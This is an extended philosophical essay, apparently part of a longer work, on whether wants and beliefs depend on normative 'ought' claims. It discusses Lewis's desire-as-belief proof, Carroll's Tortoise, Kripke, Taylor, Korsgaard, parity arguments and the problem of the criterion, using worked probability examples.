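"I want X" is a report about the speaker, and it can be false. A student may say for years that she wants to be a doctor, then realise in her first week on a ward that she wanted her father's approval. People can even be wrong about a choice they made seconds ago. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.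 A report of a want therefore needs evidence, like any other claim about a person, and a chain of reasons that leads to "I want X" has led to another belief.

Wants have the opposite direction of fit to beliefs, so a want that the world fails to match is unsatisfied but not mistaken. A want moves the person who has it, but it may not justify anything. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagined a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't hope to hear music or news, and he has no further purpose. The urge explains why he turns the radios on, but it hardly shows that he has any good reason to. Ordinary wants seem to differ because there is something attractive about their objects, such as the sister's life or an end to pain. But then the attractive feature, rather than the want, provides the justification. Some philosophers, including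 Christine Korsgaard, argue that without a further norm a want does not even give someone a reason to take the means to satisfying it.

A want is evidence only of its own existence and of whatever tends to go with it. A man's thirst may be evidence that he is dehydrated, but it is not evidence that there is water in the next valley, however much he needs it.

### Could a want be a belief about what is good?

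If wanting something were the same as believing that it would be good, wants could be correct or mistaken, and they could serve as premises. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that this idea conflicts with the standard theory of how rational people revise their beliefs and wants.

Let *A* be some proposition and *G* the proposition that it would be good if *A* were true. In the simplest version of the idea, things are either good or not, and a person wants *A* exactly as much as they believe *G*:

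V(*A*) = P(*G*),

where V(*A*) is the strength of the want on a scale from 0 to 1. Decision theory, in the version Lewis used, has its own formula for V:

V(*A*) = Σ P(*w* | *A*) × *v*(*w*).

This is the expected-utility formula again, except that *A* can be any proposition and each outcome *w*, with value *v*(*w*), is a complete way the world might be. The probabilities are already conditional on *A* being true, so V(*A*) should stay the same if the person learns that *A* is true and nothing else.

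The first formula gives the strength of the want as P(*G*) before the person learns *A* and as P(*G* | *A*), the probability of *G* given *A*, afterwards. Since the want has not changed, the two must be equal, so learning *A* does not change the probability of *G*. This must hold whatever else the person has learned, but Lewis showed that it cannot, except in trivial cases.

Suppose a woman is waiting to hear whether her sister got a job. *A* is the claim that the sister got it, and *G* is the claim that her getting it would be good. The woman gives *A* a probability of 0.5 and *G* a probability of 0.6, and regards them as independent. A friend on the hiring panel, who must not reveal the result, tells her truthfully that *A* and *G* are not both false. She rules out that possibility and scales up the probabilities of the other three so that they add up to 1.

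| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Got the job, and it is good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Got the job, and it is not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Did not get it, and it would have been good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Did not get it, and it would not have been good | 0.20 | 0 |

Her probability for *G* is now 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, so her want should also have a strength of 0.75. If she then hears that her sister did get the job, her probability for *G* becomes 0.375 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6. According to the first formula, her want has dropped from 0.75 to 0.6, but according to the second it should not have changed.

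Huw Price (1989) proposed that the strength of the want should equal P(*G* | *A*) from the start. In the example this is 0.6 at every stage, so the conflict disappears. Lewis replied in *Desire as Belief II* (1996) that this proposal is consistent, but that it makes some desires compulsory and does not turn desires into beliefs. On Price's formula, someone who is certain which complete world is the actual one must value it at 1 if it is good and at 0 if it is not, regardless of the person's own wants. Every rational person would therefore have to give each fully described world the same value as every other rational person does.

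Other critics reject the claim that learning *A* leaves the want for *A* unchanged. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek (1997) pointed out that it can fail in causal decision theory, which Lewis favoured. That theory values an act by what it would bring about, and learning that one will perform the act can change one's opinion of its effects. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson (2016) found a problem even within the theory that Lewis used. Its standard form gives a value of zero to anything a person is certain of, much as people stop hoping for what they already have. The woman's want should then fall to zero when she hears the news. Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless refuted the versions with only two levels of goodness, using a different argument. Versions with more levels can survive if the meaning of "it would be good" can shift with the person's beliefs. Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) had already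 suggested such a shift as a way to avoid Lewis's proof.

Lewis's result is therefore strong against the simple equation but much weaker against its variants. Still, an instrumentalist would gain little from one of the variants that survive it. If the woman's want is a belief that the job would be good for her sister, it can be mistaken, and one may ask what grounds she has for it. She might cite the salary or the colleagues, but she could not cite her want for her sister to have the job, because that want is the belief she was asked to support.

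## The view that reasoning itself contains an "ought"

Kelly has a reason to believe what his friend says about the end of the film, but instrumentalists struggle to find a want that gives him that reason. Other philosophers think he can have the reason without any such want. They say that anyone who draws a conclusion is subject to an "ought" simply by reasoning, much as anyone who plays chess is subject to the rule for moving bishops, although people can't give up reasoning as they can chess. Wentworth's reader meant something similar in saying that a person who removed every "should" would no longer be thinking.

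### A Tortoise who accepts every premise

The best-known argument for the view comes from a comic dialogue, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Two things that are each equal to a third are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

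The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles protests that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this in his notebook as a further premise, C, and accepts it, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

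Each new premise has the form "if everything written so far is true, Z is true". None of these premises was logically necessary, because A and B cannot both be true while Z is false. They also cannot help the Tortoise psychologically, because each only adds to the list of sentences the Tortoise accepts, and drawing a conclusion is different from accepting more sentences. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's conclusion that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Formal logic supports this, since a system with axioms but no rules of inference proves only its axioms, while the "natural deduction" systems that Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s have rules but no axioms and prove all the usual theorems.

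Nobody published a response to Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle about a barbershop that he published the year before (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017). Philosophers have since discussed the Tortoise puzzle at length, and they usually conclude that a reasoner has to follow some rule that is not among the premises.

If that is right, Wentworth's exercise may miss something, because it removes words from sentences. Magnus and Mandle, in *What kind of is-ought gap...?*, point out that either a premise or a rule can license an inference. Someone who goes from "the weather is nice" to "we ought to have a picnic" may be relying on an unstated premise about what to do in nice weather, or may have a rule for moving from the first thought to the second. If they rely on a premise, Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" holds,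 and only a normative premise can bridge it. If they rely on a rule, they could delete every "ought" from their premises and still reason by a normative rule.

But a rule that someone follows without stating it may just be how they work. A pocket calculator goes from "2 + 2" to "4" without a premise that it should. A naturalist can say that the Tortoise lacks a disposition most people have, and can explain why that disposition is worth having without using an "ought". For example, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Of the four ways in which P and Q can be true or false, only one makes both premises true, and Q is also true in that one.

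Turp (2011), in *Naturalism and the Problem of Normativity*, finds answers of this kind insufficient. He considers Penelope Maddy's attempt to give logic a scientific foundation and argues that even a successful explanation of how people infer would not justify their inferring that way. He is right that explaining and justifying are different tasks, but Carroll's dialogue doesn't show that people must justify how they infer before they can reason. Achilles had presumably drawn many conclusions already without such a justification.

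### Rules for applying rules

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) develops a similar regress about rules in general, which he takes from Wittgenstein. One can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a man has the rule "wear a coat when it is below 10 °C", and he is unsure whether it applies when it is 11 °C with a bitter wind. He could adopt a second rule, to go by the air temperature and ignore the wind, but he would then have to decide where to measure it, because the air in his porch is warmer than the air in the street. If correct behaviour always consisted in obeying a stated rule, he would need a rule for applying each rule and could never begin. Brandom concludes that stated rules depend on norms implicit in what people do.

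As with the Tortoise, one may wonder why these have to be norms rather than habits. Brandom answers that a habit does not distinguish getting something right from getting it wrong. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) has the standard example. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Their answers so far fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says "5". That is a mistake if they meant addition but correct if they meant quaddition, and their past answers don't show which they meant. Including the answers they would give in future doesn't help much, because people can also make mistakes out of habit, such as regularly forgetting to carry the one.

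Brandom says the difference lies in how people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. One objection is that this treatment is also just something people do. Brandom replies that people can also correct others wrongly, so there are norms at every level. Stephen Turner, in *Explaining the Normative* (2010), argues that habits and people's reactions to one another explain everything the hidden norms were meant to explain. Wittgenstein seems to have been content to stop at "This is simply what I do".

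Kripke's example is harder for the naturalist to answer than Carroll's, because a bare tendency seems too little to make "5" a mistake. But the example doesn't establish an "ought". Calling "5" incorrect may only classify it as an answer other than the sum, and one can do that without adding that anybody ought to give the sum.

### A plate on a desk

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has written on decision theory, argued in *Is Requires Ought* (2019) that every "is" claim relies on at least one "ought" claim. Her example is the belief that there is a plate on her desk. She believes this because she sees a plate, and she thinks that makes the belief likely to be correct because her visual system is there to give her accurate information about the objects around her and is working well. Taylor considers what a thing "is there to do" to be very close to, and perhaps the same as, what it ought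 to do. She can test her eyes by checking whether what she sees fits with what she hears and remembers, but then she is relying on her ears and memory to work as they should.

Taylor applies the same argument to things she does deliberately. If she believes a theorem because she has checked the proof, her belief depends on having checked it properly. She is using herself as a tool, and she expects the tool to do its job, as she would expect of a fork. She concludes that she must either accept that she ought to check proofs properly or drop the belief. She doesn't treat these "oughts" as the foundation of everything else, since each may depend on further facts "in a giant web of interdependence". She also doesn't think they determine what anyone should do with their life.

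She also argues that nobody can leave the "oughts" to other people. If a professor decides to publish false theorems, his decision is evidence that similar mathematicians before him decided the same, and therefore that the mathematics he learned is unreliable. One reader replied that false theorems are hard to get away with because others can check the proofs. Fear of a corrupted literature should therefore restrain mathematicians less than other researchers, yet mathematics appears to have less fraud than other fields.

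When readers pressed her on what she meant by "should", Taylor gave a definition. An agent believes "I should do X" if and only if it has a set point of making "I do X" true. A set point is the value that a control system works to maintain or reach, such as the 100 °C of Worley's kettle. (She borrowed the idea loosely from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory treats wants as predictions.) To believe that one should do something is, on this definition, to be trying to bring it about. She then sketched a proof, which in outline goes like this:

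1. A reflective agent believes that there is a plate, and believes that it believes this.
2. It also believes that some well-functioning system produced the belief, and that it is itself an essential part of that system.
3. It therefore believes that it is functioning well.
4. Nothing functions well by accident, so it believes that it is trying to function well.
5. Trying to do something is having a set point, so it believes that it has a set point.
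6. If it is coherent, it really does have one.

Taylor supports the second step with probabilities. Suppose an agent gives the plate a probability of 0.5 before looking, and thinks that its eyes would report a plate whether or not there was one. Then

P(plate | report) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

The report gives the agent no evidence, so becoming certain of the plate because of it would be incoherent. If the agent thinks that its eyes report a plate that isn't there only one time in a hundred, the probability that the plate is there is 0.5 ÷ 0.505, or about 0.99. So an agent that considers where its beliefs come from has to think that the source is fairly accurate. But the number that changed, from 1 to 0.01, is an error rate. The agent needs a belief about how its eyes work, and the calculation includes nothing about how they are to work.

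One can rely on a source of information even if providing information is not its purpose. Climate scientists infer past droughts from the width of tree rings. Trees do not grow rings to keep records, so a tree with misleading rings has not failed at anything. If a scientist can ask why the rings are likely to be right and answer with an error rate, Taylor can presumably do the same for her eyes.

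### Cats and theorem provers

One of Taylor's readers objected that a cat's brain seems to build a useful map of the world without the cat ever wondering what it ought to do. The reader said that one could credit cats with hidden "oughts", but one could do the same for a rock, and it would not help to predict anything. Taylor replied that cats are probably not reflective, so her argument does not apply to them, though it does apply to people who reason about what cats know. She added that if we credit cats with beliefs at all, the best account she knows is that a cat steers round obstacles because it takes its eyes to be informing it about them, whereas treating a rock that way explains nothing.

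The reply about rocks is fair, but the rest of it concedes much of the thesis. If cats have accurate beliefs without accepting any "ought", then belief as such doesn't need one. The thesis now covers only "is" claims made by thinkers who ask for credentials. The same reader observed that this leaves out most people most of the time, since they have mostly accurate beliefs and seldom ask what produced them.

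Another reader suggested a computer program that proves theorems from the axioms of arithmetic. Its output doesn't seem to depend on any "ought", and it would not change if the program became part of a larger agent with desires. Taylor answered that the program cannot ask where its axioms came from, but the mathematician who uses it can. The mathematician must make sure that the axioms match those in the textbook, that someone has tested the code for bugs, and that the formulas typed in mean what they are supposed to. The mathematician can be justified in trusting the result only by accepting such "oughts".

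The reader who had brought up cats objected that, in a precise sense, a program either behaves as those axioms require or doesn't. If it prints "2 + 2 = 5", one can establish that this isn't a theorem without any "ought". Taylor agreed, given a fixed program and a fixed set of axioms, but insisted that a person's *justified belief* that the two match still requires "oughts".

Whether that is so depends on a dispute about justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists hold that a person knows something only if they have good enough reasons available to reflection, and externalists deny this. An externalist can say that the cat knows where the sofa is. Taylor limits her claim to agents that can justify their beliefs to themselves, so she in effect considers only the kind of knowledge that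 interests internalists.

A third reader suspected that the argument depended entirely on the word "reflective". The reader said that one could build a competent system that didn't track its own consistency, and Taylor would just say it wasn't reflective enough. This objection is only partly fair. Being reflective, in the sense of having beliefs about where one's beliefs come from, commits an agent only to facts about accuracy. The "ought" enters with the idea of a function, and again in step 4, which requires that functioning well be the result of trying. The reader who had mentioned cats also thought the steps about trying were the most likely to fail. A healthy eye works well because evolution shaped it, and its owner need not be trying to do anything.

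Taylor's argument is much stronger when applied to checking a proof. Someone whose gaze just slides down the page hasn't checked anything, so a person who believes they have checked a proof must believe they were trying to read it correctly. But on Taylor's definition, this "should" is a goal the agent has, with the direction of fit of a want. The argument therefore supports the claim that some inquiry needs wants, but not that an "ought" binds people whatever they want. Wentworth could accept that some inquiry needs wants, since a set point is a mechanism one can describe. The reader who brought up cats tried replacing "oughts" with "set points" in one of Taylor's claims, and found the result interesting, quite possibly true and so far unproved.

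### Epistemology without justification

Kim (1988), in *What is "naturalized epistemology"?*, raised a related objection to Quine's proposal to study belief as a part of psychology. He argued that a purely descriptive study would be a different subject from epistemology. Kim traces the main business of Western epistemology to Descartes' question of which propositions are worthy of belief. That business is to find the criteria by which we ought to accept or reject beliefs, and then to work out what we know by those criteria. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Kim points out that justification is the only specifically epistemic part of this analysis, because belief belongs to psychology and truth to semantics or metaphysics. A theory that drops justification is therefore no longer a theory of knowledge.

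Quine replied that epistemic norms are engineering advice about how to predict. Even if that reply fails, Kim's complaint is about what the subject should be called and what it should study. People could go on finding things out even if nobody had a theory of which beliefs were worthy.

Kim also made a broader claim, that without a normative concept of rationality we could not ascribe beliefs to anyone. Suppose a woman says it is pouring, then puts on sunglasses, waters the garden and hangs out the washing. We would start to doubt that she believes what she said, because we work out people's beliefs by assuming that their words and actions make sense together. In *Kim's Critique of Quine's Naturalized Epistemology*, Bayer takes Kim to mean that anyone who gives up norms must also give up belief.

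We do use such an assumption, but it could be a generalisation about people, like a doctor's assumption that a patient's heart is on the left. We expect someone who believes that it is raining to bring the washing in, and we revise our opinion of what she believes if she doesn't. Kim's argument needs the further premise that we can identify the pattern we look for only as how a person *ought* to think. He also held that justification depends on facts, so that two beliefs cannot differ in justification without differing in some factual respect. A naturalist who knew all the relevant facts could at least describe everything that makes one belief justified and another not.

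Putnam made the charge more fiercely, calling Quine's position "sheer epistemological eliminationism" (quoted in Murphy (2014), *Hilary Putnam's 'Why Reason Can't Be Naturalised'*). In Putnam (1982), *Why reason can't be naturalized*, he argued that thinkers are committed to some substantial kind of correctness. He wrote that convincing ourselves that no thought is right or wrong, including that one, would be "a self-refuting enterprise if there ever was one" (quoted in *Hilary Putnam on Thinking and Normativity*).

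That would be self-refuting if "right" meant "true", because anyone who says that no thought is true implies that this thought isn't true either. But Quine did not give up truth. Putnam's charge applies to him only if truth itself is partly normative, and Kim, who sided with Putnam on justification, classed truth as a notion that is not specifically epistemic.

### Taking the means to one's ends

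Wentworth allowed himself to say "X is useful for Y" and "I want Y". Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that these, even together, are not a reason to do X. One of her examples is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He knows this and wants to live, but he refuses the injections because he has a horror of needles.

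Howard seems irrational, and the question is why. If a person's end is whatever they want most, as shown by what they do, then Howard's end is to avoid needles, and he has taken a good means to it. On this account, "take the means to your ends" would not be advice, because nobody could fail to follow it. Suppose instead that Howard's end is to live past fifty, even while his fear is stronger than his desire to live that long. Then he can fail to pursue his end, but the strength of his wants no longer explains why he ought to have the injections.

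If he also wants to take the means to his ends, that want gives him one more end, and he still needs to take the means to it. Adding the want doesn't get him to act, just as adding premise C didn't get the Tortoise to accept the conclusion. Korsgaard concludes that the principle cannot be one of the things a person wants, and that to will an end, rather than wish for it, is to commit oneself to taking the means.

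This is a serious problem for instrumentalists, who need at least one norm about means and ends that doesn't come from any want. It also supplies the "ought" that Papineau still had to explain after Broome's objection.

It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to describe what happens. The expected-utility formula ranks Howard's options, and whether he takes the top one is a separate fact about him. Most people usually do, fear prevents some, and one can predict that at forty-nine Howard will regret not taking it. A person who has given up "should" can say all this, but they cannot say that Howard is making a mistake unless "mistake" means something like "an action he will wish he had not taken".

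### If moral reasons go, do reasons to believe go too?

Wentworth advised people not to start the exercise unless they could give up moral realism. Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007) tries to show that this costs more than it seems to. (Taylor discovered after writing her essay that her argument resembled his.) J. L. Mackie had argued in 1977 that moral facts would be too strange to exist, partly because they would give people reasons to act whatever they happened to want. Cuneo points out that reasons for belief seem to be strange in the same way. Kelly's unwelcome reason to believe what he hears about the film is an example. The argument then runs:

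1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, such as the fact that someone has a reason to believe something.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.

Philosophers call this a parity argument, or a "companions in guilt" argument. Those who reject its conclusion have to deny one of the premises.

Chris Heathwood (2009) denies the first, because he thinks an epistemic fact may be just a fact about probability. Someone who agrees that a proposition is very likely given all their evidence, but wonders whether the evidence makes it reasonable to believe, seems not to have understood the question. But someone who agrees that a lie would make everybody happier can still sensibly wonder whether it would be right. Reasons for belief would then be ordinary facts, and moral reasons could be doubted even if reasons for belief could not.

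In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (2014), Christopher Cowie argues that the two premises are in tension. The first requires epistemic facts to be so similar to moral facts that neither kind can exist without the other. The second requires epistemic facts to be harder to deny than moral facts, because otherwise the argument would persuade nobody who doubted morality. But whatever makes them harder to deny may be a relevant difference between the two kinds. This doesn't prove that such a difference exists, but Cuneo has to explain, without appealing to one, why epistemic facts are harder to deny.

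This answer suits Wentworth best, since it lets him drop moral facts and keep evidence. Its weak point is the claim that probability given the evidence is an ordinary fact. If an urn holds 90 red balls and 10 black ones, the chance of drawing a red ball at random is clearly a fact about the urn. But it is less clear what sort of fact makes it likely, given the fossils, that birds descend from dinosaurs.

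Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer accept the first premise and deny the second. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Olson denies that any reasons, including reasons for belief, bind people regardless of their aims and roles. He still accepts that things can be correct or incorrect relative to a standard. A sentence can be incorrect by the rules of grammar, and a belief can be incorrect by the standard of fitting the evidence, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to comply. Streumer's *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) defends an error theory about all normative judgements, according to which they ascribe properties that nothing has.

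### Does the second answer defeat itself?

Cuneo replies that people who deny that there are reasons for belief contradict their own theory if they offer reasons to believe it, and that nobody needs to take any notice of the theory if they offer none.

The theory implies that there is no reason to believe it, but it is not a contradiction, because a claim can be true when there is no reason to believe it. If a ship sank on a Tuesday and every trace of it is lost, it is still true that it sank on a Tuesday, even though nobody has any reason to think so.

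Olson can also offer an argument without offering reasons in the sense he rejects. He can present premises he believes and show that they cannot all be true if his conclusion is false. A listener who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion then has at least one false belief, which is an ordinary fact about the listener. Most people who notice this change their minds. Olson can rely on that tendency without claiming that they ought to have it, just as a comedian can rely on people to laugh.

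Streumer accepts a more awkward consequence of his version. He thinks that people cannot believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Anyone who fully understood his error theory would see that it implies there is no reason to believe it, so nobody, including Streumer, can believe it. He regards this as an advantage, because it explains why the theory seems incredible and weakens several objections to it. But a false theory could have the same advantage, so this is hardly evidence that his is true. His psychological claim is also doubtful. The man at his kitchen window believed that it was 4 °C without any opinion about reasons, and someone who does reflect may be satisfied that the evidence makes something likely without ever asking whether the evidence also has authority over them.

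The charge of self-defeat therefore fails against Olson, who needs only truth, evidence and people's habit of responding to them. Faced with the Tortoise, he can say that A and B are never true without Z, and that creatures who stop short of Z tend to miss a great deal. But if the Tortoise agrees and still does not accept Z, Olson cannot say that it ought to. Defenders of a norm of reasoning can say so, but that would only give Achilles another sentence to write in the notebook, and the Tortoise would be no more likely to accept Z.

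## The view that beliefs need no final ground, and the problem of the criterion

The woman who saw three eggs in her fridge did not need a theory of knowledge to believe they were there. Supporters of the fourth view think that beliefs in general can likewise be good without resting on a final reason, so nobody needs to find an "ought" or an "I want" beneath them. These supporters have to answer an ancient argument that people cannot begin to sort good beliefs from bad ones unless they have already done so.

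### Sorting apples

René Descartes compared a person's beliefs to a pile of apples. The rotten ones infect the others, so he proposed to inspect them all and keep only the sound ones. Roderick Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, explains why beliefs are harder to sort than apples. Most people know how a bad apple looks and tastes, but to recognise a bad belief they need a method, and some methods are bad too. A good method keeps true beliefs and throws out false ones, so checking a method requires already knowing which beliefs are true.

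This circle is the problem of the criterion. It goes back to Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher who probably lived in the second or third century CE, and Montaigne revived it in the sixteenth century. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus also describes a more general problem. Anyone who offers a proof can be asked for a proof of that proof, and must then go on forever, argue in a circle or assume something without proof. Sextus objects that if one person may assume something without proof, an opponent may just as well assume the opposite.

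Chisholm separates two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it, and describes three ways to respond. A "particularist" begins with known cases. G. E. Moore, for example, held that he knew his hand was a hand, and took this as reason to reject any philosophical theory that implied otherwise. A "methodist" begins with a rule, such as John Locke's rule that beliefs must come from sense experience. A sceptic says that neither question can be answered before the other, and suspends judgement on both.

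Chisholm sides with Moore. He objects that Locke's rule was sweeping and that Locke never explained how he arrived at it. When David Hume applied the rule strictly, he had to give up knowledge of trees and houses and was left with little more than his present sensations. Chisholm prefers to work out rules from clear cases, as Aristotle did with the rules for valid syllogisms. One such rule is to trust the senses unless there is a reason to doubt them on a particular occasion, such as having been drugged.

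He does not claim to have refuted the alternatives. He writes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", and he supports his own choice with little more than the remark that we do know many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* points out that this remark just repeats the particularist's assumption. The sceptic is no better off, although suspending judgement looks cautious. The argument for it assumes, without proof, that neither question has an answer independent of the other, which Moore and Locke deny.

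### Why a chain of reasons must stop or loop

Part of the difficulty is purely mathematical. Suppose a person has *n* beliefs, and each rests on at least one belief in the set. We can start a list with any belief, add one that supports it, then one that supports that, and continue for *n* steps. The list then has *n* + 1 entries, but there are only *n* beliefs, so at least one appears twice. The entries from its first appearance to its second form a chain of support that leads from that belief back to itself.

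Suppose the man with the thermometer has just four beliefs. He believes that it is 4 °C outside (A) because he believes his thermometer is accurate (B). He believes B because the local weather station is accurate and agrees with his thermometer (C), and he believes C because the station's makers tested it against good instruments (D). If D also needs support from one of his beliefs, that belief must be A, B, C or D itself, and any of these makes the reasoning circular.

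A person cannot meet three demands at once: that every belief is supported by another belief, that support never runs in a circle, and that chains of support are finite. Foundationalists accept some beliefs without support from others. Coherentists allow circles. A few philosophers, called infinitists, accept endless chains, though it is hard to see how a finite brain could use one.

Demski's *Circular Reasoning* (2024) includes another way out, in which something other than a belief supports a belief. When the man looks at his thermometer, the sight of the column at "4" might justify his belief directly. A want is not a belief either, so in principle it could also end a chain of justification. But the proof gives no reason to favour a want over a sight, or over a belief that has no support.

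### Purpose as the missing support

Worley begins his 2021 essay on the problem of the criterion by asking what counts as a sandwich. Suppose someone's definition requires a sandwich to be exactly three inches tall, and they check one with a ruler. How do they know that the ruler is right, or that they read it correctly? Worley concludes that every answer assumes something. He thinks the best policy is to accept assumptions that serve some purpose, while remembering that the problem remains. On this view, knowledge is better or worse only relative to a purpose that somebody has already chosen. He later defended a similar conclusion with the argument about kettles.

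A purpose probably can't justify the choice of a test for beliefs. A carpenter keeps a ruler because the shelves she cuts with it fit. Her purpose determines what counts as success, but she has to look to find out whether the shelves fit, and what she concludes is another belief. If every belief needs a test, this one does too. If this one doesn't, perhaps "this board is three feet long" didn't need one either.

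Worley denies that people may believe whatever suits them. For most of us, he says, the purpose should probably be to predict what we observe. But that "should" needs support too. If a further purpose supports it, that purpose needs support in turn, and if something else does, not everything rests on purposes. A reader posting as cousin_it preferred particularism because reasoning always needs a basis but doesn't always need a goal. For example, a proof in arithmetic depends on its axioms, whatever the mathematician's goal.

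Demski's complaint about Worley's essay was that "the problem of the criterion" covers at least four questions:

- **How can one answer the sceptic?** Demski would concede that probably nothing is certain. Someone who gives "there are three eggs" a probability of 0.99 can still make breakfast.
- **How does the regress end?** This troubles only people who insist on demands that they cannot meet together.
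- **Where does knowledge come from?** This is a question for science, and the circle becomes an extra test. A theory of the brain has to allow for brains that could discover it.
- **How should people manage their beliefs?** Demski regards this as the core question, and answers to the others do not settle it.

He warned that people who have answered one of these may think they have answered the rest. Anyone who uses Worley's account of where knowledge comes from to support the objection to Wentworth runs that risk.

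Demski also denied that people would lose their knowledge if they failed to justify it. He argued that they are already some kind of thinking machine and will by default go on running as before. Worley partly conceded the point. He wrote that at the time of the essay he could not see how anyone could know things without being able to justify them formally, but that he now understood better how they could.

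Demski thinks self-trust is the harder problem, especially for a reasoner that can rewrite itself and might delete whatever it cannot justify. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows why. A formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. If the system is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Demski thinks this obstacle largely disappears for a reasoner that works with probabilities and accepts some risk of error.

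Another commenter, clone of saturn, rejected the problem's starting point, saying it seemed to assume that someone had dropped an empty box labelled "truth" in a person's lap, and that the person had to fill it before beginning to think. The commenter said people invent and refine that label as they grow up, because it helps them make sense of the world and talk to others. TAG replied that this is a modest way of dealing with the problem but doesn't show that there isn't one.

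The reply is surely right about how people learn. A toddler knows where the biscuits are long before learning the word "true". But people also have to choose between conflicting sources, and the history of a word won't help them do that. When the thermometer reads 19 °C and frost covers the lawn, the man needs a reason to trust one over the other. He has a reason to trust the frost, because he knows that frost melts above 0 °C. He doesn't need to know what all his beliefs finally rest on, as long as some of them are not currently in dispute.

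### Checking a mind with the same mind

Yudkowsky made this a general policy in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). To decide whether to trust his brain, he considers how well it works and where it came from, much as he would with anything else. He sees reason to doubt it, since brains evolved on the savanna and not for mathematics. But natural selection would soon have eliminated brains that expected the future to be unlike the past, so he gives his own some trust. He uses his brain for this inquiry because he has nothing else to use. He leaves every assumption open to question, and if one of his principles does badly, he changes it and re-examines everything with the improved set.

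Observations cannot settle such questions by themselves. Yudkowsky imagines an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If the urn's maker picked the chance of red at random from all values between 0 and 1, the chance that the next ball is red is (3 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2) = 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the eleven left are red, so the chance is 7/11. He also imagines beings who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, but they stick to their method because it has never worked before, which by their own reasoning makes it more likely to work next time.

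That is an excellent reason by their standards. This is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's policy, because they too are examining their methods with the methods they have. He does reject some circular arguments, such as a sheet of paper which says that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Someone could write that without observing anything, so it can't be a way to learn about helium. But he admits that he relies on common sense to tell such arguments from his own. In *Circular Reasoning*, Demski finds that Yudkowsky mostly attacks the content of the circular arguments he dislikes, and fails to identify a structural difference between them and his own.

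There is a partial test, though. Demski warns against counting the same evidence twice when reasoning in a circle. Suppose Ann sees a notice that is four times as likely to be there if the library is closed as if it is open. If she started at even odds, she should now be 80% confident that it is closed. She tells Ben, and later Ben tells her that the library is closed. If she treats his remark as new evidence of the same strength, her confidence rises to 94%, and after another round it passes 98%, even though there has been no new evidence since she read the notice.

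Another mistake is to use a method's own results as evidence that the method is reliable. Suppose the man reads "4" on his thermometer, concludes that it is 4 °C, and notes that the thermometer was right again. After a hundred mornings he has counted a hundred successes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the worry that such reasoning makes knowledge too easy to acquire. It adds that the obvious remedy, trusting a source only after knowing it is reliable, leads back to the problem of the criterion.

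A less drastic remedy is to ask whether a check could have failed. The man's comparison with the weather station could have, since he might have been wrong far more often than he was. The thermometer that checks itself will always pass, and so will the sheet of paper on its own test. Demski makes the related point that an argument which returns to its starting point without contradiction slightly supports that starting point, because it could have led to a contradiction.

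This test also fails to expose the beings who expect reversals, because they count each failure of their method as evidence for it. Yudkowsky's critics are therefore right that he has no rule that would reveal every bad circular justification to someone reasoning within it. Philosophers with a similar approach face the same limit. Michael DePaul defended a method of adjusting particular beliefs and general rules to one another until they fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to accept Chisholm's view that every response to the problem of the criterion begs the question.

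When Yudkowsky asks whether to trust Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, he looks at how well it has worked on past problems and whether this seems like the kind of universe where it would work. Someone who wanted quite different things could look at the same record and reach the same verdict. His policy therefore doesn't seem to rest on a want, although he ends by saying that the point is to win, and Worley classes him as a pragmatist for that reason.

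### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested why some beliefs need no supporting reasons. In notes from the last year and a half of his life, published as *On Certainty* (1969), he discussed Moore's claim to know that he had a hand. Wittgenstein wrote that if a blind man asked him whether he had two hands, he would not look to make sure. If he could doubt that he had two hands, he saw no reason to trust his eyes, since he might equally well test his eyes by checking whether they showed him two hands.

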